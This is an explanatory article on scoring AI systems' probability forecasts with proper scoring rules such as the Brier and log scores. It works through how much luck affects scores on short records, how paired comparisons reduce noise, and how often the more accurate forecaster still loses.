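# Scoring AI forecasts on small numbers of resolved questions

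## What does a proper scoring rule guarantee?

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. A proper scoring rule gives honest probabilities the best score on average. Meteorologists devised the first scoring rules to check weather forecasts, and economists and psychologists later used them to elicit people's beliefs. Researchers now also use them to score large language models' forecasts of elections, court rulings and company results, and public tournaments compare the models' scores with those of skilled human forecasters. But the guarantee holds only on average, and an AI forecaster usually has a record of only a few dozen to a few hundred questions. Over so few questions, a lucky forecaster can outscore a skilled one.

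A forecasting question comes with a deadline and written criteria for deciding the answer. For example, Metaculus, an online platform that runs regular forecasting tournaments for AI systems, asked in early 2026 whether OpenAI would file papers for a stock-market listing before March 15. A forecaster replies with a probability, say 0.2. Once the answer is clear, someone checks the criteria and resolves the question as yes or no. Some questions can't be resolved because the wording proves ambiguous or the data never appear, so the platform annuls them and they receive no score. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%.

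### The Brier score and the log score

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed a way to score probability forecasts. If q is the stated probability of yes, and X is 1 when the outcome is yes and 0 when it is no, the Brier score is the average of (q − X)² over the questions. Lower is better. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25.

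The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. If q is the forecast probability of yes, the score is ln q after a yes and ln(1 − q) after a no. Higher scores are better, a perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 0.5 scores −0.69. Published tables use different sign conventions. For both rules, lower scores are better in Waghmare and Ziegel's *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), but higher scores are better in MacKay's *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025).

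Suppose an AI system answers three questions.

| Question | Probability of yes | Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | yes | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| Second | 0.30 | no | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| Third | 0.60 | no | 0.36 | −0.92 |
| Average | | | 0.16 | −0.50 |

By both measures, the system did better than a constant forecast of 0.5. If it had forecast 0.99 on the third question instead of 0.60, its average Brier score would have risen to 0.37, which is worse than the constant forecast's score but not extreme. Its average log score would have dropped to −1.73. With a forecast of 1.00, the average log score would have dropped to minus infinity, and no later forecast could have raised it. MacKay compares this to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer play.

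The rules also differ when a question has three or more possible answers, because the Brier score then depends partly on how the forecaster spread probability over the wrong answers. In MacKay's example of a football match that the first team wins, a forecast of 50% win, 30% draw and 20% loss gets a slightly better Brier score than one of 55%, 45% and 0%. The log score ranks the second forecast higher because it gave the win a higher probability.

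### Why the honest report is best

Let the event have probability p, and let the forecaster report q. The Brier score will be (1 − q)² with probability p, and q² with probability 1 − p. Its expected value is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster can't affect the first term, p(1 − p). The second, (q − p)², is zero at q = p and positive everywhere else, so q = p is the best report. If p is 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for a report of 0.7, 0.22 for 0.8 and 0.25 for 0.9. As q increases, the expected log score, p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), rises until q reaches p and then falls.

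A scoring rule with this property is called proper, and there are infinitely many. MacKay sets out the general recipe, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. The recipe starts with a curve over the interval from 0 to 1 that bends upward throughout. A forecaster who reports q is assigned the tangent line to the curve at q, and the score is the height of that line at the outcome, 0 or 1. The expected score is then the height of the line at p. The tangent lies below the curve except at the point of contact, so the expected score is highest when the forecaster reports p. The curve p² − p yields the Brier score with its sign reversed, and p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) yields the log score.

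*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as strictly proper if reporting your actual belief is the only way to maximize your expected score. A rule that awards one point when the forecast is on the right side of 0.5 and nothing otherwise is proper but not strictly proper. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 expects the same score from reporting 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99, so the rule gives them no reason to report 0.7 in particular.

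Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast q and the outcome X, rather than its square, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Nobody observes the true probability p of a real event, so the guarantee is relative to the forecaster's belief. Honestly reporting that belief gives the best expected score when the expectation is calculated with the belief in place of p. The belief may still be wrong. If it is 0.8 and the true probability is 0.7, the honest forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.01 worse per question than that of an honest forecaster who believes 0.7.

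If p is instead the true probability, the same formula implies that a forecaster who knows all the true probabilities will score better in expectation than anyone else. But Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so calling one of them better requires naming the rule. Suppose events have a true probability of 0.95, and one forecaster always says 0.999 while another always says 0.85. The first is better on the Brier score, falling short of the ideal by 0.002 per question, compared with 0.010 for the second. On the log score the shortfalls are 0.148 and 0.051, so the second is better, because the log score heavily penalizes the near-certain forecaster for the rare surprises.

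The guarantee is also limited to the expected score, which averages over all possible outcomes. The realised score depends only on the outcomes that occurred, and in hindsight the best report on every question was 0 or 1. If an event has a true probability of 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.7 has a better expected score than one who says 0.8. But the one who says 0.8 scores better if the event happens, so the worse forecaster has a 70% chance of winning on a single question. Trying to finish first is also different from maximising the expected score, and MacKay notes that honest probabilities can be a poor choice when only the winner gets a prize.

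By the law of large numbers, a forecaster's average realised score approaches their average expected score as they answer more questions with independent outcomes. Under a strictly proper rule, the forecaster who gives the true probabilities therefore scores best "in the long term", as Waghmare and Ziegel put it, but the law does not determine how many questions that takes.

The standard error measures the typical distance between an average over the scored questions and its long-run value. Halving it takes four times as many questions. In the example, the forecaster who says 0.7 scores either 0.09 or 0.49 on each question. If fifty separate questions all have a true probability of 0.7, the standard error of that forecaster's average is about 0.026. The long-run advantage over the rival who says 0.8 is only 0.01, so luck can easily hide it.

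The comparison is more precise when both forecasters answer the same questions and we subtract their scores question by question. A surprising outcome worsens both scores, and much of that effect cancels in the difference. Over fifty shared questions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.013, compared with about 0.047 if each forecaster had answered a separate set of fifty. Even the smaller figure exceeds the 0.01 advantage. The overconfident forecaster would finish ahead in about 28% of contests with 30 shared questions and about 22% of those with 50.

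Bosse and colleagues call forecasting "sample-hungry" for this reason. A picture of a cat can be given the correct label, but the correct label for a forecast would be the true probability, and we observe only a single yes or no.

### Why AI forecasters have short records

Forecasting platforms hold thousands of resolved questions, but most are unsuitable for scoring an AI system. A language model learns from text collected up to some date, its training cutoff, and may have learned the outcome of a question that resolved before then. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives the example of a question on whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. This question is a fair test of a model only if it resolves after that model's cutoff.

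Researchers have tried to work around this with backtests, in which a model answers old questions as if the date were earlier. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes how information about the answers can still leak in. A search tool restricted to old pages can still rank them by what later proved important. For example, one query returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College that was relevant only because of the events of January 6, 2021. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. If a set contains only questions that had resolved by August 2024, then one asking whether something will happen by 2030 is probably there because it has already happened. In one such set, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for a forecaster who knew that they had resolved by then. The sound method is to record forecasts about future events and wait for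 the questions to resolve.

Forecasts can take years to score. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast risks to humanity, and its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. An AI system's forecasts on those questions would have taken just as long to score. Tournaments for AI systems use questions that resolve faster, but they still take months. Metaculus collected forecasts for its spring 2026 season from January 7 to April 15, on events resolving as late as May, and published its analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), on September 2. Questions that resolve within days would give results sooner but test only short-range forecasts.

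Meanwhile, the models change. Metaculus enters its own bots, which run different models with much the same instructions. Those that placed well used OpenAI's o1-preview in the fourth quarter of 2024, o1 in the first quarter of 2025 and o3 in the second. By spring 2026, the best of them used GPT-5.1. One model's record is at best indirect evidence about its successor, so the count of resolved questions starts again with each new model.

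Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch partly solved the same problem. Their AI agents wrote questions in the autumn of 2025, researched them in late October and saved the research. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro near the end of the year, the team could give it that research and collect its forecasts on the same questions. This works only for models whose training data end before the questions resolved.

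The table compares some record lengths with the earlier example, in which one forecaster says 0.7, the other says 0.8, and the true advantage is 0.01. The third row shows ForecastBench, a benchmark the Forecasting Research Institute uses to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people whose past forecasts have proved accurate.

| Record | Resolved questions | Standard error of the difference in the example |
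|---|---|---|
| Human forecasts from 2022, scored by mid-2025 | 38 | 0.015 |
| Metaculus, spring 2026, questions shared by bots and professional forecasters | 99 | 0.009 |
| ForecastBench, minimum for the preliminary ranking | 225 | 0.006 |
| Metaculus, spring 2026, all scored bot questions | 297 | 0.005 |
| Bosse and colleagues, late 2025 | 1,499 | 0.002 |

The last column assumes that every question adds independent information, which makes the larger sets look more informative than they are. ForecastBench can reach 225 questions about ten days after a submission because software generates them from recurring data such as share prices and economic series, but Bosse and colleagues object that such questions tend to be highly correlated. For their own set of 1,499, AI agents drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts, and automated checks rejected nearly nine in ten.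 Of the questions that remained, 121 still concerned diplomacy over the war in Gaza, where one event could settle many questions at once. ForecastBench's operators warn in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that their 2026 scores depend on which questions were realised, and that the ranking may shift as more resolve.

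## How much of a score is luck?

Even a forecaster who states the true probability can't control how the question resolves, so every score is partly chance. The scoring formulas show how much.

### The spread of a single score

A forecast of q has a Brier score of (1 − q)² after a yes and q² after a no. The gap between the two is 1 − 2q, so the score equals

q² + (1 − 2q)X,

where X is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Only X is random. Its variance, meaning its average squared distance from its mean, is p(1 − p) when the true probability is p. Multiplying a random quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, so the variance of one Brier score is

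p(1 − p)(1 − 2q)².

For the log score, the gap between a yes and a no is ln q − ln(1 − q), or ln(q/(1 − q)). Statisticians call this the logit of q, or the log-odds. It is 0 at q = 0.5, 1.39 at 0.8 and 4.60 at 0.99, and it has no upper limit as q approaches 1. The variance of one log score is

p(1 − p)(logit q)².

Both are cases of a general result in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011). Under any scoring rule, the variance of the score is p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the score after a yes and the score after a no.

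Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 to an event whose true probability is also 0.8. The Brier score is 0.04 with probability 0.8 and 0.64 with probability 0.2, so the expected score is 0.16. The standard deviation is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is larger than the expected score. Over 30 independent questions like this, the standard error of the average score is 0.24/√30, or about 0.044. The expected result is 24 yeses and 6 noes, and each extra no adds 0.02 to the average. The same forecasts would therefore average 0.12 with 4 noes and 0.20 with 8.

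The next table gives the same calculation for other probabilities, always for a forecaster who reports the true one.

| True probability and forecast | Expected Brier score | Standard deviation | Expected log score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.10 | −0.67 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.24 | −0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.24 | −0.33 | 0.66 |
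| 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.10 | −0.06 | 0.46 |

A forecaster who always reports 0.5 gets the same score on every question under either rule, so a stable score is not evidence of skill. MacKay remarks that luck does not exist for this forecaster.

Real question sets mix easy and hard questions. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, simulated a forecaster who knows every true probability, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Over 300 events, the median Brier score was 0.167, and 95% of the simulated scores fell between 0.144 and 0.190. Adding random errors of up to 0.2 to the forecasts raised the median to 0.179 and the range to between 0.156 and 0.203. A score of 0.17 would be unremarkable for either forecaster. The two ranges still overlapped with 1,000 events.

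### Uncertainty, exposure and penalty

MacKay separates the luck from the skill with an identity. With the sign set so that lower is better, it reads

(X − q)² = p(1 − p) + (1 − 2q)(X − p) + (q − p)².

The unavoidable uncertainty, p(1 − p), and the penalty for forecast error, (q − p)², already appeared in the expected score. MacKay calls the new term, (1 − 2q)(X − p), the exposure. Only this term depends on the outcome, and it averages to zero. For a forecast of 0.8 on an event with a true probability of 0.7, the terms are as follows:

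| Part of the score | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Exposure | −0.18 | +0.42 |
| Penalty | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Brier score | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Skill affects the expected score only through the penalty, which is by far the smallest of the three parts here.

The unavoidable part of a score varies a great deal between question sets. Hoessly points out that if the true probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the forecaster tracks it perfectly, the expected score worsens by 0.07, whereas a forecast error of 0.1 worsens it by only 0.01. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who reports those two rates averages about 0.149. One who predicts every rare-event question perfectly but still says 0.5 on the coin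 flips averages 0.125, which is better by 0.024. Replacing 12 of the coin flips with rare-event questions would improve the first forecaster's average by about as much, with no gain in skill. Two AI systems' Brier scores on different question sets are therefore weak evidence of which system is better.

### Why small errors barely show

The penalty is small because the expected score changes little near the true probability. If p is 0.7, moving the report from 0.7 to 0.8 improves the score by 0.05 after a yes and worsens it by 0.15 after a no. Weighted by their probabilities, these are a gain of 0.035 and a loss of 0.045. The move is therefore a sizeable bet on yes that worsens the expected score by only 0.01.

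In general, a forecaster who reports p + e instead of p changes the score by

e² − 2e(X − p).

The expected penalty for an error of e is e², so halving the error divides it by four. The chance part has a standard deviation of 2|e|√(p(1 − p)), which only halves when the error halves, and which equals the size of the error when p is 0.5.

| Forecast error | Expected cost per question | Standard deviation of the chance part, p = 0.5 | Ratio |
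|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 50 |

With an error of 0.1, it takes 100 questions for the standard error to shrink to the size of the expected penalty for that error. As forecasters improve, the luck in their scores shrinks more slowly than the penalty for their errors, so good forecasters are harder to tell apart than mediocre ones. For small errors, the ratio of luck to penalty is the same under the log score, so switching to it does not remove the difficulty.

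### What cancels when two forecasters share questions

In practice the rival is another forecaster with errors of their own. If the two report q₁ and q₂ on the same question, the paired Brier difference is

(q₁ − X)² − (q₂ − X)² = (q₁ − q₂)(q₁ + q₂ − 2X).

The only random piece is −2(q₁ − q₂)X, so the variance is

4p(1 − p)(q₁ − q₂)².

The corresponding variance for the log score is p(1 − p)(logit q₁ − logit q₂)².

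Suppose the true probability is 0.8 and two forecasters say 0.80 and 0.75. Their scores on a single question have standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.20, but the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of only 0.04. Both leaned towards yes, so most of their luck is shared and cancels. The remaining luck comes from the gap between their forecasts. Over 30 such questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.007, about three times the better forecaster's expected advantage of 0.0025.

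*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) warns that these correlated chance variations complicate testing whether one contestant is more accurate than another. Using the difference between the two contestants' scores on each question deals with the correlation directly, since each question then contributes a single number.

The cancellation depends on both forecasts being on the same side of 0.5. If one forecaster says 0.6 and the other 0.4, either outcome improves one score and worsens the other. With a true probability of 0.5, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.20 on a shared question, compared with 0.14 on separate questions of the same kind. Sharing questions still ensures that neither forecaster gets an easier set.

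Under the log score, disagreements of the same size count for more near 0 and 1. At a given true probability, the gap between 0.98 and 0.99 adds about as much luck as the gap between 0.50 and 0.67. Under the Brier score, the second gap adds 17 times as much as the first.

Some AI benchmarks already use paired differences. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) draws 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and compares each pair of models by their Brier difference on the questions both answered. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) compares each AI agent with the market instead. An agent's "Alpha Score" is the Brier score of the market price minus the agent's own, so an agent that copies the price gets zero. In one of the paper's examples, the market says 0.60, the agent says 0.80 and the event happens, so the agent scores +0.12. If the event had not happened,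 the agent would have scored −0.28. If 0.80 is the true probability, the agent's expected score is 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.16. Even when the agent is exactly right and the market is off by 0.2, the standard deviation due to luck on a single question is four times the agent's expected gain.

### A bound that needs no true probabilities

These variances all contain p(1 − p), and a single outcome isn't enough to determine it. Lai and colleagues note that substituting the outcome X for p always gives an estimate of zero, because X is either 1 (yes) or 0 (no). One of their remedies is to group events that have the same probability, as banks do with similar loans, and estimate p from how often the events in each group happen. Questions about elections and court rulings rarely come in such groups.

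MacKay's alternative uses the fact that 4p(1 − p) is never more than 1. If the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of the average paired Brier difference over N questions is then at most

δ/√N,

where δ is the root-mean-square disagreement: square the gap between the two forecasts on each question, average the squares and take the square root. Anyone with the two lists of forecasts can calculate it before a single question resolves. For forecasters who typically differ by 0.1, the bound is 0.01 over 100 questions and 0.018 over 30. MacKay suggests treating a gap of two standard deviations as evidence of a real difference, which here means 0.02 and 0.037.

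The bound is exact when every true probability is 0.5 and too high otherwise. It overstates the standard deviation by a quarter if the probabilities are all 0.8, and is more than twice the standard deviation if they are all 0.95. Lai and colleagues used the same bound to compare rain forecasts for Queens, New York, from June 2007 to March 2009. Forecasts made two days ahead were worse than those made one day ahead by 0.021, with a 95% margin of 0.010. Forecasts made five days ahead were worse than those made four days ahead by 0.010, but the margin was 0.011, so nearly 22 months of daily forecasts were not enough to show whether the extra day made a difference.

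AI researchers often report gains of about this size. In *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), an AI agent received written lessons drawn from its earlier forecasts, and its Brier score improved from 0.135 to 0.122 over three rounds, with the last round contributing 0.001. If two versions of such an agent differed by 0.05 on a typical question, the bound on luck over 300 questions would be 0.003. The total gain of 0.013 would clearly exceed that bound, but the last round's gain would not.

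### Confident misses and the limits of the bell curve

Reading two standard deviations as 95% confidence assumes that the average score follows a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. The central limit theorem makes this approximately true for long records of independent questions. For short records of confident forecasts, the distribution of the average score is often far from symmetric.

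Take 30 questions on which both the forecast and the true probability are 0.95. A hit has a Brier score of 0.0025 and a miss 0.9025, so the average is almost entirely a count of misses:

| Misses in 30 | Probability | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 0.003 |
| 1 | 34% | 0.033 |
| 2 | 26% | 0.063 |
| 3 or more | 19% | 0.093 or worse |

The expected score is 0.048, and the forecaster does better than that 55% of the time. Most short records make confident forecasts look slightly better than they are, and a minority make them look much worse. This skewness shrinks slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of questions.

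The same thing happens in a paired comparison. Suppose one forecaster says 0.95, another says 0.80, and the true probability is 0.9. The first is closer, but gains only 0.0375 on the second with each hit and loses 0.2625, seven times as much, with each miss. Over 30 such questions, the better forecaster is still ahead after three misses but behind after four.

The scoring rule determines how much one miss can worsen a forecaster's score. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) points out that no single Brier term can exceed 1. A miss at 0.99 adds about as much penalty as six average questions from the earlier example with p = 0.8, and a miss at 0.999 adds hardly more. Under the log score, the first miss adds as much penalty as nine such questions and the second as much as fourteen.

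In the third quarter of 2024, Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* compared the median forecast of nine AI bots with that of ten professional forecasters. Its head-to-head score for each question is the bots' log score minus the professionals', multiplied by 100. The bots averaged −11.3 over 113 questions, with a 95% interval from −21.8 to −0.7. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 57 points on a single question, five times the average gap. On each of the bots' five best questions, the professionals had given a probability above 89% or below 11% and been wrong. If the professionals say 90% and the bots say 60%, the bots lose 41 points if the answer is yes and gain 139 if it is no.

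Metaculus attributed those five results to luck rather than to overconfident professionals, but the evidence is compatible with either. The highest fifth of the professionals' forecasts averaged 83%, and 72% of those events happened. That group contained only about 23 questions, so the observed frequency has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and a shortfall of 11 points is not unusual.

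The normal approximation is least reliable when misses are rare. In the example with forecasts of 0.95, 21% of records contain no miss. All 30 scores are then identical, so the estimated standard error is zero and the confidence interval is the single point 0.0025, one-nineteenth of the expected score. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes the same failure in tests that mark AI answers right or wrong. In its simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short. They come from repeatedly resampling the observed questions, so they can't account for a kind of miss that never occurred in the record.

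The problem is extreme in earthquake forecasting. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) simulated earthquakes from a five-year forecast for Italy and calculated 95% intervals, assuming a normal distribution, for the score difference between rival forecasts. The differences in Brier score had a lopsided distribution with two peaks, and their intervals were too narrow for some pairs of forecasts and too wide for others. The intervals for the log score usually contained the true difference less than 95% of the time, but never less than 88%.

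Having many questions helps little if nearly all of them resolve the same way. With 10,000 map cells and a true probability of 0.001 in each, only about ten earthquakes occur. Serafini and colleagues calculate that the Brier score would then fail to distinguish the true forecast from one a third as high in 79% of cases. Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino (2008), in *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score*, found that establishing skill on infrequent events takes a few hundred forecasts. When all cells share one probability, Serafini and colleagues avoid the bell curve by calculating the interval from exact binomial probabilities for the number of earthquakes. When the probabilities differ, as they do in any set of questions put to an AI system, there is no such exact formula, so they use approximations and simulation.

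## How often does the better of two forecasters lose?

Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and a rival is off by e on every question. The rival's expected Brier score is worse by e² per question, but luck can more than make up for that. Over N independent questions with the same true probability p, the average paired difference has a standard error of 2e√(p(1 − p))/√N, which follows from the variance of a single difference. The better forecaster's expected lead is therefore e√N/(2√(p(1 − p))) standard errors, and the chance that the rival finishes ahead anyway is about

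Φ(−e√N / (2√(p(1 − p)))).

Here Φ is the normal cumulative probability, the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls below a given number of standard deviations from its mean. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(−1) is 16% and Φ(−2) is 2%. When p is 0.5, the formula reduces to Φ(−e√N):

| Rival's error | 30 questions | 100 questions | 400 questions | 1,500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 14% | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
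| 0.10 | 29% | 16% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 39% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| 0.02 | 46% | 42% | 34% | 22% |

MacKay gives the same 16% and 2% for an error of 0.1 over 100 and 400 questions. Halving the error has the same effect as dividing the number of questions by four, so an error of 0.05 over 400 questions also gives 16%. The middle rows are probably the most relevant to AI systems, because in simulations by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, AI agents differed from the market price by 0.003 to 0.008 in expected Brier score, which is the penalty for an error of about 0.05 to 0.09.

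If the rival always errs in the same direction, the result depends on how many events happen. Suppose every event has a true probability of 0.45 and the rival always says 0.55. The rival wins if more than half the events happen, because the observed frequency is then closer to 0.55 than to 0.45. A reader commenting on Nikos Bosse's essay *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* calculated the exact binomial chance of this as 24% over 51 questions and 8% over 201. The formula gives the same figures. It is less accurate for small errors over short records, because the number of events that happen must be a whole number. For an error of 0.05 over 30 questions, the formula gives 39%, but the exact chance is 43%.

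An error of a given size is easier to detect when the true probability is near 0 or 1, because the outcomes vary less. If the true probability is 0.9 and the rival says 0.8, the rival wins about 18% of the time over 30 questions and 5% over 100.

### When both forecasters make errors

The statistician David Aldous simulated contests between two imperfect forecasters in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*. Each simulated tournament had 100 questions, ten at each true probability from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. On a question with true probability p, a forecaster with error σ reported either p + σ or p − σ, chosen at random for each question. Reports below 0 became 0, and reports above 1 became 1. The table shows how often the more accurate forecaster got the better Brier score.

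| Error of the more accurate forecaster | Rival's error 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | | | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.15 | | | | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0.20 | | | | | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | | | | | | 0.73 |

A forecaster with errors of 0.10 loses to one with errors of 0.15 in 22% of tournaments. Aldous notes that the result depends roughly on the difference between the two errors. A difference of 0.05 gives the better forecaster a 73% to 78% chance of winning, and a difference of 0.10 gives an 87% to 92% chance.

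If the two forecasters' errors are e₁ and e₂, with e₂ the larger, the better forecaster's expected advantage per question is e₂² − e₁², or (e₂ − e₁)(e₂ + e₁). The luck in the comparison is proportional to the root-mean-square gap between their forecasts, which is √(e₁² + e₂²) when the two err in independent directions. For a given e₂ − e₁, larger errors therefore increase both the advantage and the luck. Because the ratio of e₂ + e₁ to √(e₁² + e₂²) is always between 1 and 1.41, the ratio of advantage to luck depends mostly on e₂ − e₁.

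For a given advantage in expected score, the better forecaster loses more often when both forecasters are poor. Suppose the advantage is 0.01 per question over 100 questions, each with a true probability of 0.5. If the better forecaster gives the true probabilities and the rival is off by 0.10, the better one loses 16% of the time. If they are off by 0.200 and 0.224 in independent directions, the advantage is still about 0.01, but the better one loses about 37% of the time.

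All these figures are for two contestants; in one of Aldous's simulations with 300, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate.

### Finishing ahead and being significantly ahead

Bosse, then a researcher at Metaculus, compared a perfect forecaster with noisy ones under the log score. He added normally distributed noise to the log-odds of the probabilities instead of shifting the probabilities by a fixed amount. He reasoned that moving from 50% to 55% is a small update, from odds of 10:10 to 11:9, while moving from 94.5% to 99.5% is a much larger one, from 189:11 to 199:1. He ran 1,000 simulations, each with 1,000 independent questions whose true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and compared the forecasters on different numbers of those questions.

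The noisiest forecaster, whose log-odds included noise with a standard deviation of 1, had an average log score of −0.58, compared with −0.50 for the perfect forecaster. Over 50 questions, it still beat the perfect forecaster about 8% of the time. A forecaster with half as much noise, which moved its forecasts by 6.5 percentage points on average, won about 24% of the time.

Bosse also used a paired t-test to see how often the perfect forecaster was significantly better. The test checks whether the average difference is larger than luck would plausibly produce between equally accurate forecasters. At the usual 5% level, this requires a lead of about two standard errors. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in accuracy, the test detected the difference less than half the time. Against the forecaster with half the maximum noise, the normal approximation implies that the perfect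 forecaster finishes ahead over 50 questions 76% of the time, but significantly ahead only about 10% of the time.

In return, the test rarely favors the wrong forecaster. In the same example, the noisy forecaster would be significantly ahead in well under 1% of contests. For this reason, Serafini and colleagues recommend three verdicts: prefer the first forecast, prefer the second, or express no preference. In their example with 10,000 map cells, where the true forecast is compared with one a third as high, the true forecast has the worse average Brier score about 13% of the time. With a 95% confidence interval, the Brier score leads to the wrong preference only 0.05% of the time and the right one 21% of the time. The log score leads to the right preference 30% of the time, and to the wrong one as rarely as the Brier score does.

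A win that isn't statistically significant is still some evidence that the winner is the better forecaster. Suppose one of two forecasters always gives the true probability of 0.5 and the other is off by 0.1, but we don't know which is which. If each was equally likely beforehand to be the better one, the winner is the better one with a probability of 71% over 30 questions and 84% over 100. If the two might be equally good, a win is weaker evidence, because one of them has to finish ahead anyway.

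Readers of Bosse's essay debated whether such differences matter. One suggested that if 100 questions aren't enough to tell which of two forecasters is better, perhaps nobody needs to care. Another replied that being consistently off by 10 percentage points does matter, and that even an error that large is hard to detect with standard tests. The reply seems right for anyone who acts on the forecasts. Someone who takes a precaution whenever the risk exceeds 75% will make the wrong choice every time the forecast is 80% and the true probability is 70%.

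### What the models assume

Both simulations treat the questions as independent. Real questions often share a cause, which usually makes the better forecaster lose more often. Suppose 100 questions with true probabilities of 0.5 fall into 20 groups of five, and each group is decided by its own single event. If the rival errs by 0.1 in the same direction throughout a group, the 100 questions count as only 20, and the better forecaster loses about 33% of the time instead of 16%. If the rival's errors point in random directions within each group, the event's effects on the rival's score largely cancel, and the chance stays near 16%. Errors in the same direction are the more realistic case, because a forecaster who is too optimistic about a ceasefire will probably be too optimistic on every question that depends on it.

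The simulations also assume that a forecaster's errors are not systematically too high or too low, which Aldous calls unrealistic. But such a bias makes little difference against a perfect forecaster on independent questions, because the formula depends only on the size of the error. If the size varies between questions, the formula uses the root-mean-square error.

A more serious assumption, according to Aldous, is that the contestants' errors are independent. Forecasters who rely on the same incomplete evidence tend to err in the same direction. This favours the better forecaster, because shared errors narrow the gap between the two forecasts, and the luck depends on that gap. In his model, the algebra above gives a forecaster with errors of 0.10 about a 20% chance of losing to one with errors of 0.15. That chance falls to about 0.1% if both always err in the same direction and rises to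 27% if they always err in opposite directions.

AI forecasters may be closer to the first case. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Earlier work on human crowds found 0.1 to 0.3. The 0.77 figure is hard to interpret because the true probabilities are unknown. If errors are measured against the outcomes, an unexpected outcome increases all three models' errors. In Aldous's model, two forecasters with independent errors of 0.2 would show a correlation of about 0.8 on that measure.

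*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) also reports that leading models' forecasts on Metaculus questions from 2025 were highly correlated. But the best way to allocate five forecasts per question was to split them among four models, which suggests that some of the models' errors differ. The chance of an upset between two AI systems is therefore probably lower than the figure for independent errors, but nobody knows by how much.

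An AI system can also give different probabilities when asked the same question again. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, tests paired Brier differences but notes that its procedure leaves out this variation. The test therefore compares only the forecasts the systems produced, and another run could change the result.

### What "better" means without a true probability

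Aldous defines the better forecaster as the one closer to the true probabilities, and leaves the meaning of "true" to philosophers. One option is to define the true probability relative to some body of information, as *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) does. Suppose half of all events of some kind happen, and one forecaster always says 0.5. Another has information that divides the events into two equal groups, and forecasts 0.6 for the group in which 60% happen and 0.4 for the group in which 40% happen. Both are right given what they know, but the second has the better expected Brier score, 0.24 compared with 0.25.

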